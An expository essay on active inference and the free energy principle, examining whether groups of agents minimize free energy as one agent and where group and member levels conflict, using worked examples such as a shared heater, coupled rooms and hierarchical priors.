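# Free-energy minimization across levels: when groups of agents act as one agent, and when the levels conflict

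## Free energy, Markov blankets and what agreement between levels means

Active inference is a theory of how organisms perceive and act. It grew out of the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in the mid-2000s as an account of the brain. In this theory, perception and action both serve to keep an organism's observations close to those that a model of its world makes probable. Friston and his collaborators later extended the principle to cells, organs, animal groups and human cultures. In the extended version, a cell minimizes a quantity called free energy, and so do the body that contains it and any suitably organized group of bodies.

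The general claim that every level minimizes free energy does not settle whether a change that lowers free energy for a group also lowers it for every member or raises it for some. This is partly because "the group minimizes free energy" has more than one meaning, and even in very simple cases a group can minimize free energy in one sense but not in another.

### Surprise, free energy and preferences

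A generative model is a probability model of how hidden states of the world produce an agent's observations. It consists of a prior, which gives the probability of each hidden state before any observation, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (Bert de Vries, 2026) uses a medical test as an example. One person in a hundred has a disease, and the test comes back positive for 95% of the sick and 15% of the healthy. Those three numbers are a complete generative model, with the disease as the hidden state and the test result as the observation. Under this model, the probability of a positive result is 15.8%, and by Bayes' rule, a person who tests positive has only a 6% chance of having the disease.

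Surprise is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the model. For the positive test it is −ln 0.158, or about 1.8. The term does not refer to a feeling, so even a thermostat's reading has a surprise, given a model of that reading.

Working out surprise exactly means adding up over every possible hidden state. With two states that is trivial, but de Vries points out that a model with 80 parameters of ten possible values each already needs 10^80 terms. Variational free energy gets around the sum. Let q(s) stand for the agent's current beliefs about the hidden state s, and let o be the observation. Then

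F = D[ q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ] − ln p(o)

where the last term is surprise and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's beliefs lie from the exact Bayesian answer. The divergence is never negative, so F is never smaller than surprise. Written this way F looks no easier to compute, since the exact answer p(s | o) appears in it, but the same quantity equals the average of ln q(s) − ln p(o, s) under the agent's beliefs, and this needs only the beliefs and the model.

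A doctor who confuses the two conditional probabilities might believe that a patient with a positive test is ill with probability 95%. The divergence between that belief and the correct 6% is about 2.5, and adding the surprise of 1.8 gives a free energy of 4.3. Correcting the belief lowers the free energy to 1.8, and only a different observation can lower it further. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) distinguish perception from action in roughly this way in *The Markov blankets of life*. Perception changes beliefs and so reduces the divergence, while action changes what the agent observes and so affects the surprise.

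Active inference represents what an agent wants as prior expectations in its generative model. *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this "preference prior" specifies what kinds of observation the agent is likely to meet, and that modellers usually hold it fixed. Since the agent cannot revise the prior, it can only reduce the resulting surprise by acting until its observations match. For example, a person who likes a room at 18 degrees is modelled as an agent for whom 18 degrees is the most probable reading. The surprise is relative to this preference, so the agent can know that the room is at 22 degrees and still be surprised.

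Ordinary utilities can be translated directly into preferences. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) studies agents that play repeated games, and converts a game's payoffs into preferred probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling them to add up to one. Payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four outcomes of a two-player game become probabilities of about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Each one-point drop in payoff therefore adds exactly one unit of surprise.

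Variational free energy scores beliefs about an observation already in hand. To choose between plans an agent needs a score for observations it has not made yet, and that score is the expected free energy. In the version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, it is

G(plan) = −(expected log preference) − (expected information gain)

so that a low score goes to plans that should bring preferred observations, or teach the agent something, or both. De Vries arranges the score as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the states a plan should lead to and the states the agent prefers, and ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain in the observations even if the agent knew the state. His illustration is a robot footballer whose view of the ball is blocked: the robot first moves to where it can see, and only then commits to a run or a pass.

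A result about F does not automatically apply to G, or vice versa. F bounds surprise that has already occurred, while G depends on the agent's forecasts, including forecasts of what other agents will do. If these forecasts are wrong, the plan with the lowest G can lead to a very surprising outcome.

### Where one agent stops and another begins

A theory that assigns free energy to both cells and crowds needs a way to define an agent's boundary. It uses the Markov blanket, a set of states that, once known, makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside. Active inference divides the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inward, and active states, which carry it outward. The inside does not affect the sensory states, and the outside does not affect the active states. In an animal, these are roughly the sense organs and the muscles, while in a cell both lie at the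 surface. Waade and colleagues add that the separation between inside and outside is statistical and need not also be causal.

The free energy principle then claims that any system that maintains such a boundary can be described as minimizing the variational free energy of its sensory states. De Vries, who is friendly to the principle, says that the physics describes how the internal states change but does not force us to read them as encoding beliefs about the outside. Someone has to supply a map from internal states to beliefs, and more than one map will work. For an artificial agent, the choice of map is a design decision. So a claim that a system minimizes free energy is always relative to a generative model and a map. This seldom causes trouble for a single animal, because there is often a natural candidate for the model, but a claim about a group can depend mostly on which model and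 map were chosen.

Another worry is that the theory's criteria are too easy to meet. Kirchhoff and colleagues raise this against their own account with the example of two pendulum clocks hanging from one movable beam. Given the motion of the beam, the motions of the clocks are independent, so the beam is a Markov blanket. The clocks fall into step, so each one's swing carries information about the other's, and by the letter of the theory each is inferring the other. They call this "mere active inference" and reserve "adaptive active inference" for systems that choose among actions by the free energy they expect to follow. The distinction seems sensible, and it means that finding a Markov blanket around a flock or a firm shows only that the group does what the clocks do. Further evidence is needed to show that it selects its actions as animals do.

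The best-known form of the claim that the same scheme applies at every scale comes from two papers published in early 2018. *Answering Schrödinger's question* (Ramstead, Badcock and Friston, 2018) starts from a collection of cells. Each cell's interior is hidden behind its surface, which acts as its Markov blanket, so cells interact only through their blankets. Not every cell touches every other, and this sparse pattern of interactions defines a larger blanket, such as the outer lining of an organ, that encloses the cells within. Repeating the step gives organs within bodies and bodies within larger wholes, which Ramstead and colleagues describe as "Markov blankets all the way up, and all the way down".

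They hold that the free energy of a global blanket, such as that of a species, must conform to the same principles as the free energies of its constituents. This doesn't rule out conflict between levels, because two systems can obey the same principle and still work against each other. Two shops on one street, for example, try to take each other's customers precisely because both maximize profit. They also make the stronger claim that the existence of every level depends on every other level. This limits conflict but doesn't exclude it, since a body can survive the loss of some of its cells, though not all of them.

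Kirchhoff and colleagues come closer to the problem. They describe two tendencies in any nested system: an integrative tendency, which joins many blankets into a coherent whole, and a self-assertive tendency, which preserves each part's autonomy. They call these tendencies complementary but do not derive the conditions under which they would be. In their conclusion, they also concede that they have not shown that nested blankets arise by self-organization, and they refer to separate simulation work for that.

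One of their own examples shows how much depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. Inside its chrysalis, a caterpillar's body mostly breaks down into undifferentiated cells. If the agent is the caterpillar, it has almost completely failed to maintain itself. Following the philosopher Andy Clark, they instead take the agent to be the whole life cycle, and its model makes the breakdown probable. Both descriptions fit the same events, but free energy rises or falls depending on which agent's model is used to calculate it.

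### Three meanings of "the group minimizes free energy"

Suppose a group has N members, each with its own generative model and free energy (F₁ to F_N).

Agreement between levels can mean that the members' summed free energy, F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N, is low. Each term uses that member's own model, so the sum measures how well the members are doing overall, each by its own standard. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues track a related quantity, the sum of the members' expected free energies, and report that it does not necessarily reach a minimum even though every member is minimizing its own.

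Agreement between levels can also mean that the group has reached its joint minimum, the lowest sum its members could reach by choosing together. This minimum depends on the group's circumstances, so a group in desperate circumstances may reach it and still have a high sum, while a group in easy circumstances may have a low sum that is still far above its minimum. A group can also come to rest away from its joint minimum. In *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026) link the stationary points of what they call collective free energy to approximate Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain much by changing course alone. Players can be stuck in such an equilibrium even when another outcome would be better for all of them.

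The remaining meaning treats the group as one agent with its own blanket and observations. Someone ascribes a generative model to the group, and the group-level free energy is the free energy of its blanket states under that model. The members' preferences do not enter the formula. *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021) gives a definition of this kind for a large ensemble of simulated agents, using a "generative density" for the whole system that the modellers wrote down themselves. That ensemble is closed off from everything else, so it has no sensory or active states and can only change its internal states. A complete run of the simulation counts as one step of inference at the group level. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) also separates individual and group minimization, treating them as two viewpoints connected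 by a shared term in the energy function.

Two levels agree when a change that lowers free energy at one also lowers it at the other, and they conflict when the change lowers it at one and raises it at the other. Because agreement is a property of changes, low free energy at both levels at some moment is not evidence of it, just as two people who are both content may still disagree about what to do next. A claim of agreement also has to name the two quantities being compared, since a member can agree with the group-level free energy and conflict with the sum.

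### Two people and one heater

Two people share a room. One prefers 18 degrees and the other 22, and each preference is a normal distribution with a variance of one. Both can read the thermometer, so neither has false beliefs about the temperature. The divergence is therefore zero, and free energy equals surprise, which here is half the squared distance from the preferred temperature plus a constant of about 0.92 that can be dropped.

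At 20 degrees each person is two degrees from their preferred temperature and scores 2, for a sum of 4. At any temperature T the sum is (T − 20)² + 4, so it is lowest at 20 degrees. If only the person who likes 22 controls the heater, that person turns it up until the room reaches 22, which gives them a score of 0 and the other person a score of 8. The sum doubles from 4 to 8, even though the only agent controlling the heater did what active inference prescribes.

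A visitor who knows nothing about the occupants could record the temperature for a month and fit a model to the room as a single system. The readings cluster around 22, so the model would make 22 the most probable reading, and the room's condition would not be at all surprising under it. The last column below uses such a model, again with unit variance and without the constant.

| Room temperature | Person who prefers 18 | Person who prefers 22 | Summed | Group-level, fitted model |
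|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 22 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 25 | 24.5 | 4.5 | 29 | 4.5 |

When the room warms from 20 to 22 degrees, the group-level free energy falls from 2 to 0, but the summed free energy rises from 4 to 8. The room looks like a well-regulated agent that prefers 22, yet one of its two members is very uncomfortable. Low group-level free energy can therefore coexist with conflict among the members, and can even result from it once one side has won. The last column is also identical to the column for the person who prefers 22, so the preference the visitor attributed to the group is that of whoever controls the heater.

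But the levels conflict only at some temperatures. Cooling the room from 25 degrees to 22 improves every column in the table, as does warming it to 18 from any lower temperature. The occupants want opposite things only between 18 and 22, and the person with the heater raises the sum by warming the room only between 20 and 22. A model that is only run from bad starting points could show the levels in agreement for a long time before anyone noticed where the agreement ends.

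The result also depends on the controls. Suppose each person has a dial that pushes the temperature toward their preferred value with a force proportional to the distance from it. If the dials are equally strong, the room settles at 20, the joint minimum, although neither person is aiming for it and both keep pushing. If the second dial is three times as strong as the first, the room settles at 21, with scores of 4.5 and 0.5 and a sum of 5. The visitor's fitted model would be centred on 20 in the first case and 21 in the second, and neither occupant prefers either temperature.

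The sum counts a unit of surprise equally for each person, which gives more influence to the person with the more precise preference. If the person who likes 18 degrees has a variance of 4 instead of 1, and so a quarter of the precision, the joint minimum moves from 20 to 21.2 degrees. This is the old problem of adding up different people's utilities. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build preferences directly from payoffs, so their sum has the same problem.

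The other complication is that the example treats the preference prior as fixed. If the person who likes 18 could get used to 22, their score would drop from 8 to 0 without any change to the heater, and the conflict would disappear. Some of the agreement between levels in published models comes from such changes in the members' models, not from better choices of action. Whether the members are then doing well depends on whether they are scored by the old model or the new one.

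### What to ask of each case

The room suggests some questions to put to any claim that a group and its members both minimize free energy.

In the room, the two occupants do the inferring, and the visitor's "group" only summarises their behaviour. In other cases, only the group can be described as inferring. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) simulates a school of fish in which each fish swims faster in brighter water and follows its neighbours. No fish estimates which way the water gets darker, and a posterior over that direction exists only in a model of the whole school. The school's free energy therefore has no member-level free energy to agree or disagree with until someone ascribes a generative model to each fish as well.

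Modellers know the members' models because they write them. Waade and colleagues stress that the group's model is not known in advance and has to be reconstructed from what the group does. Other researchers derive it from the members' models, propose one and test it, or stipulate it. Fitting a model to the group's behaviour can mislead, as it misled the visitor to the room. Almost any steady behaviour is unsurprising under a model fitted to it, so a low group-level free energy is then close to guaranteed and not very informative. It is more informative to examine what the fitted model contains and whether it predicts behaviour that wasn't used to fit it.

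Agreement between levels may be proved, observed or assumed. A proof holds only under its premises. De Vries states conditions under which coupled agents count as one larger agent, then sketches a robot football team that would satisfy them, but says the sketch is not a formal derivation for football. Observed agreement comes from simulations and covers only the settings that somebody ran, as with the two dials of equal strength. Assumed agreement is the easiest to miss because it is usually built into the set-up. If both occupants had preferred 20 degrees from the start, every level would have agreed at every temperature, and no simulation would have shown a conflict.

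## Blankets made of blankets: the renormalization argument

The broadest argument that groups of agents are themselves agents comes from physics and applies to any large collection of coupled variables. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, builds it from Markov blankets and renormalization, a technique from statistical physics. Renormalizing a system means repeatedly replacing its detailed variables with a few summary variables, so that the equations keep the same form at every larger scale. If this works, a proof that a thing with a Markov blanket can be described as minimizing free energy also covers larger things made of them.

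### How the construction works

Friston starts with a set of states, each of which may be a list of several numbers. The state x_n changes at the rate

dx_n/dt = f_n + Σ_m λ_nm x_m + ω_n

where f_n is a baseline drift, λ_nm is the strength with which state m influences state n, and ω_n is random noise. Many of the λ's must be zero, because grouping the states relies on gaps in the pattern of influence.

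The grouping uses the Jacobian, a table of how a small change in each state would alter the rate of change of every other state. A nonzero entry means one state directly influences another. Friston picks a few densely coupled states as the inside of a "particle" and uses the table to find their blanket. The blanket consists of the states that influence the inside, the states the inside influences, and any other states that influence those influenced states. The inside and the blanket together make up the particle. He then repeats the search among the remaining states until every state belongs to a particle.

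Particles affect each other only through their blankets, so the equations can leave out their internal states. Friston replaces each particle's internal state with its average for the current state of the blanket, and adds the deviations from that average to the noise. This is valid only if the internal states settle much faster than the blanket states change, and if the deviations in one particle are independent of those in another.

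A blanket may still contain many states. Each eigenvector of that particle's part of the Jacobian is a weighted combination of these states that fades at its own rate after a disturbance. Friston keeps the combinations that fade slowly, which physicists call slow modes, and adds the fast ones to the noise as well.

The slow modes are the states of the next scale. They have their own drifts, mutual influences and noise, so they obey an equation of the same form as the one above and can be grouped into particles in turn. In this scheme a particle is a set of states, and each state is a slow mode of a smaller particle's blanket. The noise at each scale also comes from the scale below. It is the fast and hidden activity of the smaller particles, which looks random at the larger scale.

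Active inference takes an agent's internal states to encode its beliefs, and the construction eliminates these states first. Their averages can still be calculated from the blanket, but the next step discards part of the blanket too. The larger-scale description therefore doesn't contain enough information to calculate a member's free energy.

### Two rooms with an open door

A system with one slow and one fast variable shows what gets lost. Two rooms have a wide opening between them. Let T₁ and T₂ be their temperatures in degrees above or below the usual level, with time in hours:

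dT₁/dt = −T₁ + 4.5 (T₂ − T₁)

dT₂/dt = −T₂ + 4.5 (T₁ − T₂)

Each room drifts back towards its usual temperature and exchanges heat with the other. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives separate equations for the average temperature m and the difference d = T₁ − T₂:

dm/dt = −m

dd/dt = −10 d

The average, m, fades with a time constant of one hour, and the difference, d, with a time constant of six minutes. If the rooms start at 12 and 4 degrees above normal, m and d both equal 8. Half an hour later, m is about 4.9 and d is about 0.05. Friston's procedure would keep m and drop d, which simplifies the description and loses very little for most purposes.

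The rooms' temperatures can still differ after we drop d. If draughts continually add equal, independent noise to both rooms, d accounts for about 9% of the long-run variance in each room's temperature. The description at the next scale omits which room is warmer, and if the pair adjoins other rooms, d can affect them only as part of the noise.

### A simulated soup and a brain

Friston tries the procedure on a simulated "soup" of 128 macromolecules. Each has three electrochemical variables, plus a position and a velocity in two dimensions, which makes 896 variables in total. The macromolecules are the first set of particles. They group into 18 roughly cell-like particles, and these group into two. Only five of the 18 have any internal states, and only one of the last two does, so most of the larger particles are blankets with nothing inside. Friston also fixed in advance how many internal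 states a particle should get at each successive level (one, four and one).

Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2021), in *Parcels and particles*, use brain scans instead. They recorded one person looking at moving and stationary dots, summarised the activity in 1,024 small patches of brain, and estimated how strongly each patch influenced the others. The patches grouped into 57 particles, then five, then one. Typical time constants rose from about one second at the lowest level to between five and ten seconds at the third. Some slowing was inevitable because the procedure keeps only slow modes. They also fitted a scaling law to the four levels and extended it to social life. It gives an international conference 310 metres across a characteristic time of about four days, though they advise readers not to take that figure too seriously.

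At the top level, the single remaining particle has eight internal states, 24 sensory states and no active states, so it cannot act on anything. Its slowest mode also grows over time instead of fading. Friston and colleagues point out that such growth can't continue in a real brain and that a fuller analysis would show that the activity stays bounded. But a linear model with a growing mode has no steady state, which the free energy interpretation requires.

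The particles can also be chosen differently, and Friston calls his procedure one of many ways to divide up a system. The brain study began as a practical method for dividing scans into regions, but the theory, including whether the partition is unique, proved too involved. So a claim that some group "is" an agent at the next scale partly reflects how somebody chose to group the states.

### Three conditions for a collective agent

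De Vries turns this work into a list of conditions for engineers who want to build large agents out of small ones. He divides each member's blanket into a part that faces the other members and a part that faces the world beyond the group. The outward-facing parts together form the group's blanket. Everything else, including the signals that pass between members, counts as internal to the group.

His first condition is that members influence each other only through their blankets and the surroundings they share. This is meant to guarantee that the group has a blanket. The second is a separation of timescales. Each member's inference must run faster than the coupling between members, so that quick fluctuations average out and leave slow collective variables. The third is a collective steady state, which means that the probability of finding the group in any given state must not change over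 time, even though the group keeps changing state.

If all three hold, the group's internal and active states tend to drift towards conditions that are more probable in the steady state, which means towards lower surprise. With a suitable map from internal states to beliefs, this drift can be read as minimizing free energy. De Vries derives the result for the group by repeating the steps he used for a single agent.

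That result does not include the members' free energies, and the two rooms can illustrate what this allows. Suppose each room is a member, the average temperature m is the state of the group, and the draughts are strong enough to give each room's temperature a long-run variance of 0.55 and m a variance of 0.5. Everyone's beliefs are exact, so free energy equals surprise, measured here from its lowest value. Room 2 is two degrees cold, and then a burst of warm air heats room 1.

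| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Average | Surprise, room 1 | Surprise, room 2 | Summed | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1 |
| After | +2 | −2 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 0 |

The group's free energy falls from 1 to 0 while the sum of its members' free energies doubles. Every surprise value in the table comes from the same steady state, so the example doesn't assume conflicting preferences.

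The conflict is brief, though. The warm air's effect on the average takes about an hour to fade, while its effect on the difference fades within minutes. After a little under four minutes, the members' expected sum is lower with the warm air than without it. The separation of timescales therefore produces some agreement between levels, because a variable that fades quickly can't make the members worse off for long.

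The renormalization argument can't resolve a disagreement about a variable that the group's description keeps. The heated room with two equally strong dials settled at 20 degrees, which neither occupant preferred. A physicist who derived each occupant's model from the steady state would find 20 to be the most probable reading for both. Under those models, neither occupant would be surprised by 20 degrees, though both were still pushing on their dials. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues, 2021) makes the underlying assumption explicit by describing the generative model as just an interpretation of the steady-state density. If "preferred" means only "usual", a lasting compromise is hard to distinguish from a shared preference.

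They also claim that when all the units in a system share a generative model, each cell's free-energy minimum coincides with the minimum for the ensemble. The shared model is a premise of this claim, and renormalization does not produce it. In their simulations, it acts as a common genetic code that specifies which signals each cell should expect in each position. Sharing a model isn't quite enough to make the minima coincide. Two people who each expect to hold the only umbrella have the same model, but they cannot both be right. The model must also give the members places they can occupy at the same time, as the cells' model does.

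### One principle or one free energy?

*Multiscale integration* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2019) describes a blanket at every level from the single cell to an organism coupled with its niche. The paper treats free energy as a measure of cognitive activity that can "transcend specific spatial and temporal scales". This leads easily to the idea that a whole nest of blankets has a single free-energy functional, a formula that assigns one number to the nest, and that every level acts to lower that number.

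Friston's construction doesn't justify that step. Free energy is defined relative to observations and a generative model, and both change with scale. The rule that carries over computes each scale's drifts, influences and noise from those of the scale below. Using the same rule at every scale doesn't guarantee that lowering free energy at one scale will lower it at another.

Adding up the free energies of all the levels gives a single total. In the table above, that total rises from 4.6 to 7.3 even as the group's own free energy falls to zero. The three conditions don't imply that each level's dynamics lower the total, so that claim would need a separate argument.

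Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues also make a more modest claim, that the principle coordinates and constrains explanations at different scales. They say it isn't a theory of everything and that the boundary worth studying depends on the phenomenon and the investigator's interests. The construction supports this claim fairly well, because a common mathematical form is useful to people who study cells, brains and groups even if the levels sometimes conflict.

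Friston offers one equation relating the members of an ensemble to the whole. For particles at steady state that are exchangeable, meaning they could swap places without changing any of the statistics, he equates the average of their variational free energies with the ensemble's thermodynamic entropy, up to a constant factor. He infers that if every member tries to minimize its free energy, the ensemble's entropy will be minimized too.

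The average is the members' total free energy divided by the number of members, so a claim about it doesn't cover the free energy of the group's own blanket. The average must fall if every member's free energy falls. The difficult case is when one member lowers its own free energy by raising another's, which "trying to minimize" doesn't rule out. Exchangeability rules out some of the worst instances, such as a room where only one occupant controls the heater.

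### The commuting test

Heins asks for more than a shared form. In an appendix to his study of simulated fish schools he proposes a commuting test, which checks whether a group's physical behaviour matches a particular process of inference step by step. Let s be the full physical state of the group and y its current input. F_y is the rule by which the group physically changes, C is a summary that reads the group's beliefs off its physical state, and B_y is a rule for updating beliefs by approximate Bayesian inference. The test requires that

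C( F_y(s) ) ≈ B_y( C(s) )

On the left, the group moves and an observer then summarises its new state, while on the right the observer summarises the group first and then updates the summary. The two results must agree within a stated error over a stated range of conditions. For a random system, their probabilities must match.

A small Markov chain (a system that jumps between states with fixed probabilities) shows how a summary can pass or fail the physical half of this test. A person is in the kitchen, in the bedroom or out, and may move once an hour. The summary records only whether they are home or out. Suppose they leave the house with probability 0.3 from either room. An observer who knows only that the person is home can predict the next hour's summary as well as someone who knows which room they are in. Mathematicians call such a chain lumpable.

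Now change the numbers:

| From | To kitchen | To bedroom | To outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bedroom | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Outside | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The state "in" no longer has a single probability of leaving, because the probability is 0.5 from the kitchen and 0.1 from the bedroom. In the long run the person is at home 52% of the time and spends two thirds of that time in the kitchen, so the average probability of leaving is 0.37. A two-state model that uses this average reproduces the 52% exactly. But someone who has just come home is in the kitchen, so their probability of leaving is 0.5. The two-state model therefore has the right steady state but the wrong dynamics, which shows that de Vries's third condition does not by itself guarantee that a model passes the commuting test.

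His second condition helps. If the person moved between rooms every few seconds, the split between kitchen and bedroom would settle long before they were likely to leave, and one leaving probability would do almost as well as the full chain.

The average temperature of the two rooms passes this half of the test exactly, because its rate of change depends only on the average itself. The same holds for any slow mode of an isolated linear particle. When particles interact, the fast modes of one can disturb the slow modes of another, and the match becomes approximate. Friston removes this disturbance by also assuming that the particles are similar enough for their fast and slow modes to be uncoupled.

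None of this yet involves inference. The future average temperature can be predicted from the current one, but no one has shown that the average encodes a belief about anything. Heins's version requires the summary to consist of belief parameters and the updating rule to be Bayesian. He also wants both fixed beforehand, so that an investigator can't pick a new map whenever the old one fails.

He hasn't run the test on his own model. The estimator he uses for the school carries information from one moment to the next, and he hasn't identified which physical feature of the school would hold that memory. If the model passed, that would be strong evidence that the school's dynamics carry out the inference he ascribes to the school. It would not be evidence about whether the school agrees with the fish, which have no beliefs about the gradient.

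### How often do the blankets exist?

So far we have assumed that a system with the right pattern of influences has a Markov blanket. Critics have disputed this on mathematical grounds, separately from the question of whether blankets are real boundaries in nature or only features of a model. Three variables are enough to show the problem. Let x be outside, b the boundary and s inside. Each decays at the same rate and receives independent noise of equal strength, and x and s never influence each other directly.

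If neighbours influence each other equally in both directions, b is an exact blanket, meaning that x adds no information about s once b's present value is known. If influence runs only inward, from x to b and from b to s, as in a system that senses and never acts, b no longer separates x from s, even though there is still no direct link between them. The inside responds to the boundary's recent past, which holds information about the outside that the boundary's present value has lost. The correlation left between x and s once b is known has a size of about 0.003 if each influence is half as strong as the rate of fading, about 0.04 if they are equal, and about 0.21 if the influence is twice as strong.

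In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) systematically examined the theory in what they describe as the simplest possible systems, weakly coupled linear systems with random noise. They found that systems that suit the theory must lack asymmetries between perception and action, which is highly unusual for living things that interact with an environment. An equivalence used in the derivation also fails in general, even for linear systems, because it would require a system to be effectively decoupled from the history of its own interactions. They conclude that the theory as it stands does not straightforwardly apply to these simple systems and needs more development before anyone applies it to living ones.

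The principle's defenders accept a version of the restriction. In a system away from equilibrium, part of the motion, called solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states. One-way influences produce this flow. Friston's 2019 proof that a blanket keeps the inside and outside from driving each other assumes that solenoidal flow does not couple the outside to the inside or to the blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai had criticised the mathematics of an earlier version of the principle. The reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), states that a partition into blanket, inside and outside requires certain solenoidal couplings to disappear. It remains unclear how many real systems come close enough to meeting this requirement.

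We can be generous and accept approximate blankets. The commentary *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites work on "weak" Markov blankets in systems with very many variables and few connections. In the three-variable example, the approximation is excellent as long as the influences are weak. It gets worse as the inside responds more strongly to the outside, which is a problem for a theory of perception because perception depends on that response.

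A later reformulation changes what counts as a state. De Vries reports that Friston and colleagues have developed the principle into one of least action, the kind of law physicists use to determine a system's path through time. The action of a path here is the surprise of the whole path, so the path of least action is the most probable one. Using whole histories helps with the one-way example. x influences s only through b, so the full history of b separates the two exactly, even though its present value does not. The same is true of larger systems if the outside affects only the sensory states, the inside affects only the active states, and their noises are independent.

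Defining a blanket over histories makes the boundary less tangible. To screen off the inside of a cell, an observer must know everything its surface has done, not just its state at one moment. The reformulation also doesn't help with choosing the slow variables, and de Vries mentions it but still requires a steady state for his collective agent.

Friston's construction also assumes that a particle's blanket consists of the same states over time. He acknowledges that this is a problem for things like a candle flame, which keeps its shape while the gas molecules in it come and go. He leaves extending the mathematics to such cases for future work, and assumes meanwhile that blankets stay well defined over a suitable period. Groups such as colonies and firms also replace their members, so the construction covers them only for periods short enough that few members have left.

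## How a higher level constrains a lower one: priors passed down

Coarse-graining works upward, from many detailed variables to a few summary ones. For a group to constrain its members, influence must also pass downward. In active inference, this influence is usually a prior. The higher level changes what each member expects, and the member then minimizes free energy under its new expectations.

### Empirical priors

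In a hierarchical model, the prior at one level can depend on a variable at the level above. Statisticians call this an empirical prior because the agent has to infer the higher-level variable from data too. That variable might be the layout of a body, the plan of a team or a social norm.

A member of a larger whole can have role A or role B. The higher level supplies a prior probability of 0.9 for A, or odds of 9 to 1. The member's own observations are three times as probable if its role is B, so Bayes' rule divides the odds for A by three. This leaves odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, and the member concludes that it probably has role A even though its own observations favor B. With a prior of 0.6, the odds start at 1.5 to 1, and the same evidence lowers the probability of A to about 0.33. A more precise prior can therefore outweigh the member's own evidence, and in this example it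 does so when it gives A a probability above 0.75.

The prior of 0.9 depends on the higher level's beliefs about the whole. Suppose the whole can have arrangement X or Y, and the member has role A with probability 0.9 under X and 0.1 under Y. If the higher level is certain of X, the prior for A is 0.9. If it is 62.5% sure of X, the prior falls to 0.6. A weak prior can therefore mean that the higher level is unsure of the arrangement, or that the arrangement only weakly predicts the member's role.

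Evidence also passes from the lower level to the higher one, so a prior strong enough to outweigh one member's observations can still be overturned by independent evidence from many members. The member's observations would lower a 62.5% belief in X to about 42%, but a 99% belief only to about 98%. Ten members with independent evidence of the same strength would lower the 99% belief to about 2%.

In *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026) write this exchange as messages between levels. The lower level combines the prior from above with the evidence from below, then passes its conclusion up as evidence about the higher state. In models with continuous variables, predictions usually go down and prediction errors go up. Suppose a higher level predicts a temperature of 20 degrees with precision 3, and a thermometer with precision 1 reads 24.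 Free energy, apart from constants, is half the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by its precision. It is lowest at an estimate of 21, which is 1 degree above the prediction and 3 degrees below the reading. Multiplied by their precisions, both errors have size 3, so they balance at this estimate. The error of 1 degree goes up and can change the prediction. With the precisions swapped, the estimate would be 23.

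Whether the member in role A conflicts with the higher level depends on the model used to score its belief. Under the full hierarchical model, the exact posterior is 0.75, so a belief of 0.75 has the lowest possible free energy. Under a model in which the two roles start out equally likely, the exact posterior is 0.25, and a belief of 0.75 raises the free energy by about 0.55. The empirical prior removes this conflict by changing the member's model, much as the occupant of the heated room could have stopped being uncomfortable by getting used to 22 degrees.

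### One agent with many levels

*From pixels to planning* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2024) stacks many such links into a model called a renormalising generative model. It applies the coarse-graining construction from physics to an agent's model of the world. Each level has states and "paths", which select the rule by which the states change. A state at one level sets the probabilities of the starting state and path for a group of variables at the level below. The group then follows its own rule for a fixed number of steps before the higher state changes.

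A lift in a four-storey building could have three paths: up, down and hold. A higher state, "morning rush", would make the lift likely to start at the ground floor and follow the "up" path. The lower level would then run through the floors in order without further input from above. Another higher state, "going home", would make the top floor and "down" more likely. A third level could have a state, "working day", that starts this sequence of higher states, so the top of the model represents sequences of sequences. If the lift stays on the ground floor for several steps, "hold" becomes more likely at the lower level, which passes this result up as evidence against "morning rush".

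The software builds the hierarchy from the bottom up. It groups variables that carry information about one another, numbers each recurring pattern in a group, and uses those numbers as data for the next level. In an example from Zaghw and colleagues, two binary variables that go through 00, 01, 01 and 11 become a single variable that goes through 1, 2, 2 and 3. Each group has only one parent, which keeps the links between levels small and prevents a group from receiving incompatible priors from two parents.

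Friston and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They used thirteen examples of each digit to build a model with sixteen patches of pixels at the lowest level, then four quadrants, the whole image and finally the ten digit classes. Changing the model's belief about the digit alters the predicted pixels across the whole image, whereas changing its belief about a patch alters them only locally. After training on up to 10,000 images, the model correctly classified 95.1% of 1,000 unseen images, and 99.8% of the half that were least surprising under the model.

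All this happens inside one agent's model. A patch of pixels has no preferences, takes no actions and has no free energy of its own. In the theory, updating beliefs at any level lowers the same function, because each update improves one set of beliefs while the others stay fixed. An update at one level therefore can't raise the total, but this isn't guaranteed in a team, where each agent lowers a different function.

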